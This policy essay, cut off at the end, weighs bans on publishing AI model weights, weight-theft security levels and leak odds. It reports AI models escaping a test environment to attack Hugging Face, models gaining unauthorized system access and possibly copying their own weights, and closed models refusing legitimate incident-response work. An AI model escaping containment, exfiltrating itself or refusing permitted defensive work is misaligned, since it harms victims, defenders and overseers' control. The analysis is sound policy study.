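Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to prepare can still strike before the next one. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the public release faster. Secrecy has limits, because AI is getting better at working out what a fix changed from the compiled program. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built full exploits from 8 of 21 Windows patches, although Microsoft does not publish the source code.

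Windows users are slower to update than browser users. Mythos Preview finished all eight exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, while a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices a company manages. Many devices install it only after a forced restart on day 11. Companies delay because security teams often test a patch first to avoid crashes, and because many fixes require them to take systems offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that somebody has not patched.

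### Does a newer model keep defenders ahead?

Defenders with a better model can find a flaw before attackers do. To benefit, they also have to repair it and get the repair onto people's machines:

time to find + time to repair + time to install < head start

Mythos Preview greatly shortened the first of these. The serious flaws it found took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update, so a well-staffed company with automatic updates could finish well within four months. AI can shorten the repair too. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and fixing code, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They owned the code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer to fix it.

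A water company whose software goes unpatched for years gains almost nothing from a head start of four months, or even a year. Publishing a fix that some users haven't installed may also leave them worse off than before, because attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. Those users then need to install the fix before someone builds an exploit, which faster updates would help with but a longer head start would not.

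Newer models keep parts of the software industry ahead of attackers, but not many of its customers. Staying ahead also takes continual work, because each new generation of models finds flaws that the last one missed, and an open-weight model of similar ability follows within months.

Biological threats are harder to prepare for than software ones. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for software defenders, whereas vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles take much longer. A better model might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. Governments that wait for a dangerous biological model before they start preparing will probably be too late. They can begin some of the work, such as screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks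 and storing masks, without knowing which pathogen to expect.

Advocates of a permanent ban reply that some harms have no adequate defense, however long the buffer. Engineered pathogens are their best example. Leicht and Phillips-Robins do not propose a permanent ban, but they call perfect resilience to pathogens "costly, time intensive, and nearly impossible". If that is right, the public would still be exposed after a ten-year buffer.

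But defenses do not have to be perfect to save lives. Masks and early detection could turn a pandemic that kills a hundred million people into one that kills ten million. The reply is strongest for attacks so severe that even a weakened version would be intolerable. Delaying such attacks is valuable even if nobody uses the time to prepare, since a ban that holds for five years prevents five years of possible attacks. That could justify a longer and more intrusive ban than Toner would accept. The lack of a defense does not make the ban easier to enforce, though, because the cost of training a dangerous model falls just as fast either way.

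## The case against restricting weights

Toner still thinks developers should keep their newest weights private while society prepares. Others object even to that, because they think people defending against AI-assisted attacks need capable models on their own machines. They accept that criminals will misuse some open models, but they expect restrictions to hinder criminals less than everyone else and to leave a few companies and governments in control of a technology that everybody depends on.

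### The industry letter

In July 2026 the American and Chinese governments both signaled that they might rein in open-weight models (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). The technology industry responded on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Palantir signed it, as did Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined even though they mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not.

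The signatories want the US government to help startups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask it not to treat all distillation as theft. They argue that open weights let a hospital or a factory use AI without paying frontier prices, and protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but say that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

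Many signatories have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models only they hold. A bigger weakness is that the letter never mentions biological weapons, the main reason for proposing a permanent ban. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for most software, but the first demonstrated harm from an engineered pathogen could be a pandemic, and by then nobody could recall the weights.

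Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days in the company's *Our position on open-weights models*. He denies that he ever wanted a ban, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objects that a regulator would cause long waits for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). The two sides disagree less about a general ban than the argument suggests. But testing achieves little unless models that fail stay unpublished, so Amodei's proposal would probably restrict some weights in practice.

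### Resilience instead of denial

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case, comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They don't rely on this slow pace of change to prevent misuse. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research center at Columbia University, they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt a new tool.

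Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually has too little information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask it to summarize a person's public posts and then write a persuasive email, but so might a marketing department. A model that refuses these requests to stop criminals also becomes useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defenses where the attack arrives, through email filters, safer browsers and operating systems, and staff training. These defenses work regardless of which model wrote the email.

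They call this approach resilience, and it overlaps heavily with Toner's preparations. They differ from Toner mainly in how suspicious they are of restrictions. Their 2026 essay describes three features that make a government measure extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone predicts, before there is evidence of the harm itself.
- It falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
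- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips modest, and think voluntary testing before release could help by giving defenders more time. A permanent ban on publishing dangerous weights would have the first two features, and the third would depend on whether a legislature passed it.

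Someone who fears engineered pandemics can accept these criteria and answer that preventing millions of deaths is enough justification. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis and often differ by orders of magnitude. They think a liberal state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But nobody can confidently say how well resilience would work against a pandemic either, so the uncertainty doesn't clearly favor their side.

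Like Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan expect a ban either to fail or to keep expanding. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. A government determined to keep a capability scarce would also have to restrict access to closed models through APIs, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of a ban where these restrictions would stop. They also call a ban brittle because it could fail suddenly if one breakthrough made training much cheaper, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared.

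They admit that their plan has weaknesses. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all of this. Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws is a discouraging example. They also admit that encouraging open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but doing so would not affect weights that were already public.

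### How Hugging Face used an open model to investigate an attack

Supporters of open weights often cite an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the intruder collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried using closed AI models to help reconstruct what had happened, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands.

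The company's engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own hardware. They did work in hours that would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that a later post named Claude Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

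The attackers were two OpenAI models whose guardrails OpenAI had removed for an internal hacking test. They broke out of the test environment to steal the answers from Hugging Face, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng treats the episode as evidence in favor of open models, because a closed model carried out the attack and an open model helped after other closed models had failed to.

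Critics draw other lessons from the incident. Mallaby argues in *The OpenAI Shock* that it showed what capable models do without guardrails, and that anyone can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

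Giving trusted defenders special access to closed models is another possible answer. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into such a program after the attack, Soni and Singh reported for Reuters. This would solve the problem of refusals for well-known companies that apply in advance, but not for a small firm that seeks access only after discovering an intrusion. Defenders would also still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

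The episode is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but it doesn't show that releasing such models helps defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 also matched leading American models on tests of finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and criminals can download it as easily as defenders can. Even Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to work on safeguards because the new model was so good at hacking (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

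### Researchers, small countries and dissidents

Researchers outside the big laboratories have a similar need. They can find problems in a closed model by sending it requests. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro this way. But studying what happens inside a model usually requires the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies hold them, only those companies' employees can do some kinds of safety research. Laboratories could invite outsiders in, but unless a law required access, they would choose their own examiners.

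Small countries worry that someone else can switch off an AI service they use. In the summer of 2026, US government restrictions made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable until July 1, when Anthropic restored it to users worldwide (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*). Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model in this way, so a government that can afford twenty data-center chips can keep Kimi K3 running whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

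However, free weights do not make a country independent. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives weights away to sell the technology around them, and that this creates a new dependence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that middle-sized powers could build an alternative on open models, but only if they pool their purchasing power and agree on standards.

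Individuals may also want the weights for privacy. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident who needs help planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions are stored on a company's servers, where a government can request them or a spy can steal them. Running a model on her own laptop keeps them private. Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI, admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for much of this work.

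Dissidents and most small countries do not need a model that can design a virus, so a ban limited to dangerous models would leave them plenty to use at first. But the ban would apply above a fixed level of capability, so as models improved, it might within a few years cover most of the models that anyone wants. Hacking skill is particularly hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. Developers might learn to remove the dangerous parts of a model and publish the rest, and Anthropic describes its research with AE Studio on training models in separable modules as promising. If that works, a ban would not have to affect most of these users.

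### Power in the hands of a few

Even people who never run a model may have reason to fear a permanent ban, because the few organizations holding the strongest models would decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Brookings warns of regulatory capture, in which the approved companies shape the rules and keep newcomers out. The Center for AI Safety quotes an opinion piece in which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calls it dangerous to think that safety requires an extreme concentration of power.

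Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that when many products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. They are more concerned about people using AI to entrench inequality or undermine democracy than about AI escaping control, and they think the defense against such people is to spread power widely.

A company that charges too much or refuses too many customers now loses business to open models that are three months behind. A permanent ban would remove that competition for every model above the ban's threshold, and the gap between the companies that hold the weights and everyone else could grow each year. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint about defenders, because special access programs still let those companies decide who gets access.

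Publishing weights only partly corrects the imbalance, because it does not distribute chips. A user with twenty chips can run one copy of Kimi K3, while a company with a million can run 50,000. It also does not address what Anthropic calls its primary concern, that an authoritarian government will build a stronger model in secret and use it for conquest or repression. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, predicts that open weights would increase state power, because private investors would lose interest and governments would end up providing AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value.

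A government could instead require the holders to serve all lawful customers on equal terms and to submit to outside audits. That might be enough for a few years. But the government may be one of the holders, and a ban that lasts for decades has to stay safe under every future government, including bad ones.

### Controlling materials instead of models

A bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so Kapoor and Narayanan would put the controls there. They suggest screening DNA orders better, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the controls. Such controls also work against someone who uses a stolen model or no AI at all.

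Supplier checks restrict innocent people too. A biologist who has to wait for a supplier's approval has done nothing wrong, and the checks exist because of a predicted harm, so they have two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three features of an extraordinary measure. But they affect far fewer people than a ban on publishing weights, which is probably the better argument for them.

In Anthropic's statement, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon "with widely available materials". He presents this as a concern to be settled by testing, not an established fact. If he is right, screening orders would miss the attack. Screening also fails if one careless supplier fills the order, and benchtop machines already let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA without ordering them. Cyberattacks need no special materials, so screening does nothing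 to prevent them.

Governments can control both materials and models. Suppose controls on materials stop nine in ten of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers, and restrictions on weights independently stop nine in ten of the rest. On his assumptions, controls on materials alone remove about 26% of the risk (log 10 ÷ log 8,000), and the two together about 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that restrictions on weights won't stop nine in ten for long, and that governments that rely on them neglect everything else.

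### The cryptography precedent

Governments have already tried to keep a powerful kind of software scarce. Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography, the science of secret codes. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could communicate in secret without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976. In 1977, four years after Cocks, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method, now called RSA.

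The United States then relied on export controls. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export only weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion. In 1997 a graduate student broke one in three and a half hours by trying possible values on some 250 university computers. Computing had become so cheap that the permitted products were nearly worthless and any home computer could run the forbidden ones. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and protesters printed RSA code on T-shirts. Kapoor and Narayanan write that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the controls, and that encryption became the foundation of online banking and commerce.

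Some of those court rulings treated computer code as speech. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether this protection extends to weights, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech safeguards anyway.

Once outsiders had rediscovered public-key cryptography, controls on it had to stop people from copying files, as controls on AI weights must. But a good mathematician could reinvent RSA with pencil and paper, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. Controls on chips could therefore limit who trains a dangerous model in a way that controls on cryptography could not limit who reinvented RSA, at least until training such a model becomes cheap.

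A more important difference is that encryption mainly protects people. Criminals use it too, and the police have lost some wiretaps, but nobody can use it to start an epidemic. Most people became safer when the controls failed. The spread of a model that can guide an attack might make them less safe. The Center for AI Safety argues that attackers generally have the advantage, because a vaccine would come too late for many victims.

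Kapoor and Narayanan reply that software security has already adapted to tools of this kind. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. They are free to download, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites. Their evidence covers only software, though, and does not carry over to biology.

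They also mention dynamite, a less encouraging precedent. After its invention, terrorists used it widely, and Americans accepted more government surveillance in response. Dynamite may be a better comparison than encryption for an AI model that helps spread disease.

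## Whether a few organizations can keep weights from being stolen

Any ban on publishing weights, temporary or permanent, works only if the organizations that hold the weights keep them from being stolen. A thief can spread a dangerous model without understanding how it was made, whereas encryption spread because outsiders reinvented it. For a permanent ban to work, these organizations would have to prevent theft for decades by anyone who might want the weights, including foreign intelligence services.

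### RAND's five security levels

Most people who discuss this use a scale from RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, using stolen logins, breaking the system that checks logins, and getting around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software. The other four are physical intrusion, which includes seven methods ranging up to a military takeover of the building, eavesdropping, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting or blackmailing staff.

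Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes in real operations, though mostly to steal things other than model weights. Even very strong defenses against one category of attack don't protect a company against the others.

The experts then judged how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed by each route. They considered eight routes infeasible for criminals but feasible for states. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against one class of attacker, and includes everything required at lower levels.

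| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
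| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

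In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Even SL5 falls short of what a permanent ban needs, because RAND defines it as a system that could plausibly stop "most" top-priority operations. If a leading state made one such attempt every three years, and each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all ten attempts over thirty years would fail is about 35%.

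### What an SL5 laboratory would look like

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what a laboratory would have to build. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier laboratories to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The first draft, version 0.1, concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

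The laboratory would run its own network with no outside connection. Inside it, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that run only tested and approved code. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, and its hardware would limit how much data could leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. The secure areas would have no wireless devices and almost no windows, and shielding would keep in the faint radio signals that computers give off. At least two authorized people would always have to be present. The company would vet people with direct access to the weights most thoroughly and restrict what they do after they leave.

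Much of this does not exist yet. The design needs AI chips that protect the weights even from an attacker who controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depend on the computer's main processor for this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Adding these protections takes years because they have to be built into the chip's design. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has altered to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, and they have not yet set the limit on outgoing data.

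They are also unsure whether any encryption equipment can protect a long-distance link between enclaves from the most capable states. If none can, a developer might be unable to train one model across several distant data centers, which would be a serious drawback for companies that want to use all their chips.

Serving customers is a bigger problem for nonproliferation. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory that uses its best models for its own research, so the network they describe has no public connection. But the usual nonproliferation plan lets everyone else use dangerous models as a service, so the models must answer requests from the public over the internet. In 2024, RAND's researchers thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. For now, a company probably can't both protect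 a model at SL5 and sell access to it. It could keep the dangerous model for internal use and sell a weaker one, but then the public would lose all use of the stronger one, a much greater loss than the weights alone.

### Where the leading developers stand

Two people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, a security level at which a company can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop hackers who work for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's December 4, 2026 report.

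Anthropic disputes this account, saying RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. An outside assessment could underestimate a company's security because the company keeps some of its best defenses secret, or overestimate it because even the company may not know about some of its weaknesses.

But Anthropic's own publications don't suggest a much higher level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections designed to keep non-state attackers from stealing the weights. In an August 2026 risk report, as Faisal recounts, it conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Opus 4. It said its safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer's security is good enough either.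 *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies broadly at SL3.

So SL3 is a reasonable guess for the leading American companies, give or take a level. That may be an improvement since June 2024, when The Washington Times (2024) called security at some top laboratories "pitiful", based on work by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and had talked to insiders.

Companies have a commercial reason not to improve security further. Rosen says better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. A company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors. A legal requirement would remove much of this disadvantage,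 at least among companies in the same country. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should impose one.

### What has leaked so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading closed developer. The best-known leaks came from people who had permission to use the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. RAND counts at least one of the two leaked models, and arguably both, as among the most capable of its time.

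Model weights from Meta and Mistral leaked without anyone breaking into either company. Under a ban, any customer that keeps a copy of the weights on its own machines would have to guard it as well as the developer does.

In other incidents, intruders got in but did not take weights. A hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In 2026 a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem only from an outside tip, then contained it within 90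 minutes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that AI models have also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Thiergart and colleagues count a misbehaving model as a kind of insider, because it might try to copy its own weights out of the laboratory.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. RAND's researchers write that the most skilled intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said that most major state operations they knew of had never become public. The record is also short. If five developers had each held valuable weights for four years, and each faced a 14% risk of theft per year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that none had lost any. We therefore can't tell from experience so far whether the yearly risk is 10% or 0.1%.

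### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier models are big files, so a developer can make theft slow by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them:

time to copy the file = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

A model with 2.8 trillion weights, such as Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. Copying it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes less than four minutes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, copying it takes 2,800 days, or more than seven and a half years. Because the limit is in the hardware, it still works when an intruder controls the software undetected. RAND includes such limits from SL4 upward.

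Compression weakens the limit. Moonshot AI published K3 at about four and a half bits per weight, which would cut the 2,800 days to 1,560. A thief willing to accept a worse model might get by with two bits per weight, which would take 700 days.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the guarded model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and say that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. This assumption may not last for a fixed capability, because small models often match what much larger ones could do a few years earlier. If a model with the same dangerous capability someday fits into 28 gigabytes, a limit of one gigabyte of output a day will delay a thief by four weeks.

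Serving many customers weakens the limit further. Suppose 100 million people each receive 2,000 words a day from a model, at about six bytes per word. The service must send out 1.2 terabytes of text a day. A limit high enough to allow this would let the 2.8-terabyte file out in less than two and a half days. An intruder who hid the weights in 1% of the normal traffic would need about eight months to get them out.

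The developer can do better by running many copies of the model and limiting how much data each one can send. A copy that serves 10,000 of those customers needs to send only 120 megabytes a day, and at that rate stealing the file would take 64 years. To get it out quickly, an intruder would have to control many copies at once. But the copies probably all run the same software, so a single flaw may give an intruder control of all of them.

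RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would severely hamper legitimate use without stopping a thief. Each group could be right about different systems. A research enclave that only has to send out experiment results can have a very low limit, but a mass-market service can't, especially if it also produces images and video. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

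### The odds over thirty years

Say that N organizations hold the dangerous weights, and that each has the same chance p of losing them in any given year. The chance that none of them does in T years is

(1 − p)^(N × T)

With five holders, the chance that nobody loses the weights is:

| Yearly risk per holder | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | under 0.1% | almost zero |
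| 1% | 78% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 95% |

For a 90% chance that the weights stay secure for thirty years, each holder's risk of losing them has to be about 0.07% a year, or one loss in roughly 1,400 years. No AI developer has shown that its security is close to that level. Even 1% a year looks optimistic for a company at SL3, which by definition cannot reliably stop a state from stealing the weights.

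The odds in the five-year column are much better. If each of five holders has a 1% chance of losing its weights to theft each year, there is a 78% chance that none will be stolen in five years. Security far too weak to maintain a permanent ban could still protect the adaptation buffer that Toner wants.

The formula treats each holder's losses as independent, but the holders buy the same chips and use much of the same software, so one flaw can expose them all at once. This raises the chance of a long period without a loss, because the losses are concentrated in fewer years. In the extreme case where all five holders fail together or not at all, they are no riskier than a single holder, and the chance of lasting thirty years at a 1% annual risk per holder rises from 22% to 74%. But an attacker who fails against one holder may learn something that helps against the next.

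The yearly risk will not stay constant either. The chance of success depends roughly on the sum of every holder's risk in every year. For a 90% chance, that sum must stay below about 10.5 percentage points. One holder with a 10% risk in a single bad year would use up nearly all of it. Thirty years is long enough to include a bad year, such as one with a war, a bankruptcy or layoffs in the security team.

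Old models may be especially vulnerable to theft. A commercially obsolete model earns nothing, but if it has a dangerous fixed capability, its owner must keep paying to guard it. Deleting every copy would be safer, and a ban could require this, but the owner's newer models would presumably have the same capability and still need guarding.

The number of holders will probably grow as more developers train models with the same skill. If one new holder joins each year, the total over thirty years is 585 holder-years instead of 150. At a yearly risk of 0.1% per holder, the chance of no loss then falls from 86% to 56%.

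The formula also counts every theft as a failure. A criminal or an activist might post stolen weights publicly, but a foreign government has good reason to keep them to itself.

### Employees who leak

SL3 and higher levels are meant to stop theft by employees as well as outsiders, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Data on how often people betray secrets are scarce. The physicist David Robert Grimes gave a well-known estimate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLoS ONE, 2016). He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed.

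Grimes used three secrets that came out: the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. For each, he estimated how many people knew and how long the secret lasted, and assumed it had a 50% chance of coming out by then. From this he calculated the chance that any one person would expose the secret in a given year. The NSA case, with 30,000 people and about six years, gave the lowest rate, about four in a million. The FBI case, with only 500 people, gave about 245 in a million.

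Suppose 1,000 people in total have access to dangerous weights at any one time, and each is as likely to leak them as Grimes's people were to talk. Over thirty years that makes 30,000 person-years:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − leak rate)^30,000

The chance of a leak within thirty years is about 12% at Grimes's lowest rate and over 99% at his highest. If holders cut the number of people with access to 100, the chance falls to about 1% at the lowest rate and 52% at the highest. Cutting access helps, but the range is too wide to be much help in judging whether a thirty-year secret is realistic.

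These rates are questionable. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and including ones that never did would lower the average. On the other hand, the figure of 30,000 people for the NSA surveillance program was roughly the agency's entire workforce, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the program. If only 3,000 people knew, the rate per person would be ten times as high. Tuskegee was hardly a secret, since the researchers published results in medical journals. With only three cases, each of these choices changes the average a lot.

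Weights could leak at a much lower rate than scandals do. Snowden and the Tuskegee whistleblower thought they were exposing a wrong, and someone who agrees with guarding dangerous weights has no such motive. A whistleblower can describe a secret program from memory, but someone leaking a model has to copy the file, because nobody can memorize trillions of weights. However, some AI researchers believe on principle that everyone should have access to models, and a foreign government might pay an employee a great deal for a copy. Employees can also leave with knowledge of training methods, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says companies generally cannot isolate in one file as they can weights.

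### What could change the odds

AI is making attackers more capable. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) describes people using the company's models to attack faster and more widely with fewer resources. RAND classifies attackers largely by their resources, so a criminal group with good AI tools may be able to do what once took an intelligence agency. If so, a company whose defenses qualify for SL3 today could drop to SL2 without changing them.

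Defenders can use AI too, and those guarding weights are better placed than the water companies and volunteer programmers who struggle to install security fixes. A weight enclave runs very little software, all of it controlled by one owner. That owner also has some of the world's strongest models and can use them to find flaws before anyone else does. Over a few decades, stealing weights purely by hacking might become very difficult. Better software would do much less to prevent theft through bribery, blackmail or armed force.

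Automation could reduce the number of people who need access. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for laboratories where AI does almost all the research, and such a laboratory might need only a few dozen people near the weights. But the AI systems that replace the other staff would also need access, and an enemy might corrupt them with planted data. Version 0.1 of the standard does not yet include defenses designed specifically for models that act against their owners.

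The number of sites is likely to grow, at least for models that serve customers. If a holder keeps weights at 20 sites and each has a 0.05% chance of theft per year, the holder's total risk is about 1% per year. A 90% chance of lasting thirty years requires cutting that to 0.07%, or about one theft per site every 28,000 years. Serving everyone from two or three heavily guarded sites would be much safer, but slower for distant customers and more vulnerable to a power failure.

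Encryption becomes less reliable the longer a secret has to last. According to Faisal, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can, and it warned on December 2 that recent discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Somebody who recorded an encrypted transfer of weights in 2026 might be able to read it in 2040. Most business secrets would be worthless by then, but a model that can guide a mass-casualty attack would still be dangerous. Moving weights on guarded drives gives an eavesdropper nothing to record, but it can't protect files that companies have already sent over networks.

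## What a single public release changes

Even perfect security does not stop a competitor from publishing an equally capable model. Publication undermines a ban more than most thefts do, because a published model reaches criminals, activists and every government on the same day.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

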